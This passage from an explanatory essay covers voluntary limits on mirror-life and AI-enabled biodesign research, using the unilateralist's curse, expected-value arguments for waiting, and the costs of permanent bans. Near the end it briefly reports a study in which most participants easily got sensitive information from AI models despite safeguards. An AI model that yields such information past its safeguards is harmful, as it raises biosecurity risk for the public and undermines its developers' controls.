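In AI-enabled biodesign, one breach of a voluntary limit can increase the number of capable actors. If a developer openly releases a tool that gives a dangerous ability to anyone who downloads it, every user with a laboratory must then hold back from making the organism for the next limit to last. The wide margin that the RAND scientist wants around mirror life would keep the number of people able to take that last step small.

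### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people can breach a voluntary limit. Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that would affect everyone. Each person estimates the step's value and takes it if the estimate is positive. Because estimates vary, the first to act will often be the person who has overestimated the value most. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone in it is badly wrong. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction often pays too much.

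Suppose a piece of work is dangerous, and each scientist able to do it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With ten scientists, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 50, it is about 92%. Even if all of them are careful, someone in the larger group is very likely to go ahead.

These figures again depend on people erring independently. Scientists who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that one will go ahead alone but more likely that all of them will be wrong. The calculation also starts from the premise that the work is dangerous, so the curse is not an argument for stopping everything. If the work were safe and useful, a single scientist who went ahead would benefit everyone.

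Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what others in the group think before acting alone, for example by discussing the evidence or agreeing to follow a vote. If the ten scientists in the example voted in secret and needed six votes to proceed, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall from 40% to about three in a million. Real votes would be much less reliable because of the shared mistakes, but the improvement would still be large. People who defer in this way can still argue for their views. Kevin Esvelt disagreed with most of the people who worked on mirror cells, and changed their minds by arguing with them.

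The 2024 warning has this problem because it names no one to judge whether its condition for reversal has been met. As more laboratories become able to make a mirror organism, it becomes more likely that one will sincerely decide the condition has been met. The protein designers' commitments have the same weakness because they leave each developer to judge its own tool. A named panel would help in both cases, provided scientists agreed in advance to accept its judgment.

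### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A first breach matters less if the limit still works afterwards, as the one on heritable editing has. If 100 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of breaching a limit in any year, the expected number of breaches over 20 years is two. That might be tolerable if each breach does limited harm. But if the first produces an organism that could spread around the world by itself, the limit has failed even if the other 99 laboratories keep to it.

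Regulators treat some products differently depending on how much harm they are willing to risk before acting. Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that most foods go straight to market and regulators withdraw them if a problem appears, whereas a new drug needs approval first. The food approach makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. But it relies on someone noticing the harm and acting in time, and nobody could withdraw a mirror bacterium that had spread through soil and water.

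Charo also described Safe Genes, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aims to ensure that scientists can stop, slow or reverse a gene drive. She compared this to putting nets around a trampoline, which lets people jump much higher. A reliable safeguard would weaken the case for a strict limit on any technology, but the scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe one is possible for mirror bacteria.

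Waiting also has value when a decision cannot be undone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that creating some organism would bring a benefit worth 10 if it proved harmless and a loss of 500 if it did not, and that the chance of the loss is 1%. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or 4.9. If ten years of safe research would show whether the organism was harmless, scientists who waited would go ahead only if it was, for an expected value of 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. Discounted at 3% a year for the delay, that is worth about 7.4 today. Waiting is therefore better in this example, even though going ahead at once has a positive expected value, because it avoids the possible loss and only delays the benefit.

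The advantage disappears if the scientists learn nothing while they wait. They would then face the same gamble ten years later, which would be worth only about 3.6 today. Anyone who defends the limit on mirror bacteria mainly as a way to gain time has this problem, because nobody can safely run the decisive test and the evidence may remain incomplete however long scientists wait.

The limit is easier to defend by pointing to the size of the possible loss. If the loss in the example were 5,000 instead of 500, going ahead would have an expected value of about −40, and nobody would need more research to reject it. People who think the danger is exaggerated will assume a much smaller loss or a much lower probability and get the opposite answer. They can't settle that disagreement with arithmetic, but the calculation shows that the benefit would have to be enormous to justify even a small chance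 of a catastrophe.

Waiting is more clearly valuable for AI tools, because developers cannot undo an open release. A developer that keeps a tool private for a year can test it, consult outsiders and check whether DNA suppliers can detect its designs, and can still release it afterwards.

### The costs of a permanent limit

Delaying research also causes harm, some of it irreversible. A patient who dies during a ten-year delay does not benefit from the drug that follows. Young researchers may leave a field that has no future, taking knowledge the field would need if the limit were lifted. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early but leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The risk of entrenching an ineffective measure is extreme with a permanent ban.

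Fear of a new technology can also fade quickly. Charo recalled that the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment for 2016 listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction. Later assessments listed it only as an emerging technology to watch, and eventually left it out. A permanent ban on all gene editing in 2016 would have prevented Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment that reached patients seven years later. The example is a reason to avoid broad, permanent rules, but it proves little about mirror organisms because most gene editing affects one patient at a time.

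David Perrin, the Canadian chemist who doubts the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror organisms would probably be far less virulent than drug-resistant germs or germs that jump from animals to people. If Perrin is right, a limit broad enough to slow the development of mirror-image drugs could cause more deaths than it prevented. This objection is much weaker against a ban on only the organisms, because chemists can make the drugs without them.

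A broad limit on AI-enabled biodesign would give up much more benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict which variants of the virus would spread or escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A general halt to such models might make a pandemic deadlier. In the earlier example's terms, the benefit of most design tools is far larger than 10 and the possible loss is usually far smaller than 500. A long wait is therefore hard to justify except for the few tools that could help create something able to spread by itself.

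Charo observed that pre-market approval favours large companies that have been through it before and discourages investment in newcomers. Requiring costly approval before release could therefore shift the development of biological design tools from universities, which now produce most of them, to a few rich firms.

### AI as an aid to restraint

AI could also make a limit easier to keep. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists proposals to detect new pathogens early with AI, automatically check who may use a biological tool, and give defenders the most capable models before anyone else. A regulator could use similar methods to search purchase records, grant applications and publications for signs of work towards a mirror organism. Too few specialists would recognise these signs to do the search themselves. Imperiale suggested that automating some of the work in high-security laboratories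 might reduce accidents, as automation has done in aviation. None of these measures depends on the goodwill of someone who wants to break the limit, but most are still proposals.

AI might also reduce the number of people whose restraint matters. If difficult biological work came to depend on the most capable AI agents, the companies that run those agents could refuse to help with dangerous projects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes one model that the company released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk biology tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A few companies are much easier to watch than thousands of laboratories, and a government can regulate those companies directly.

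How much control the companies have is uncertain. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. People can also download capable models that no company supervises, and most specialised biological tools have no known safeguards. Withholding a tool may not keep it out of reach either. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information.

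A few companies would also gain great power over science, because they could decide which laboratories get help with sensitive research. A scientist they refused might have nowhere to appeal. Unless the law required the companies to show restraint, they would have to choose it while competing for customers. If five companies each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 23%. That is lower than the 40% for ten laboratories, but every customer of a company that released the model would have access to it.
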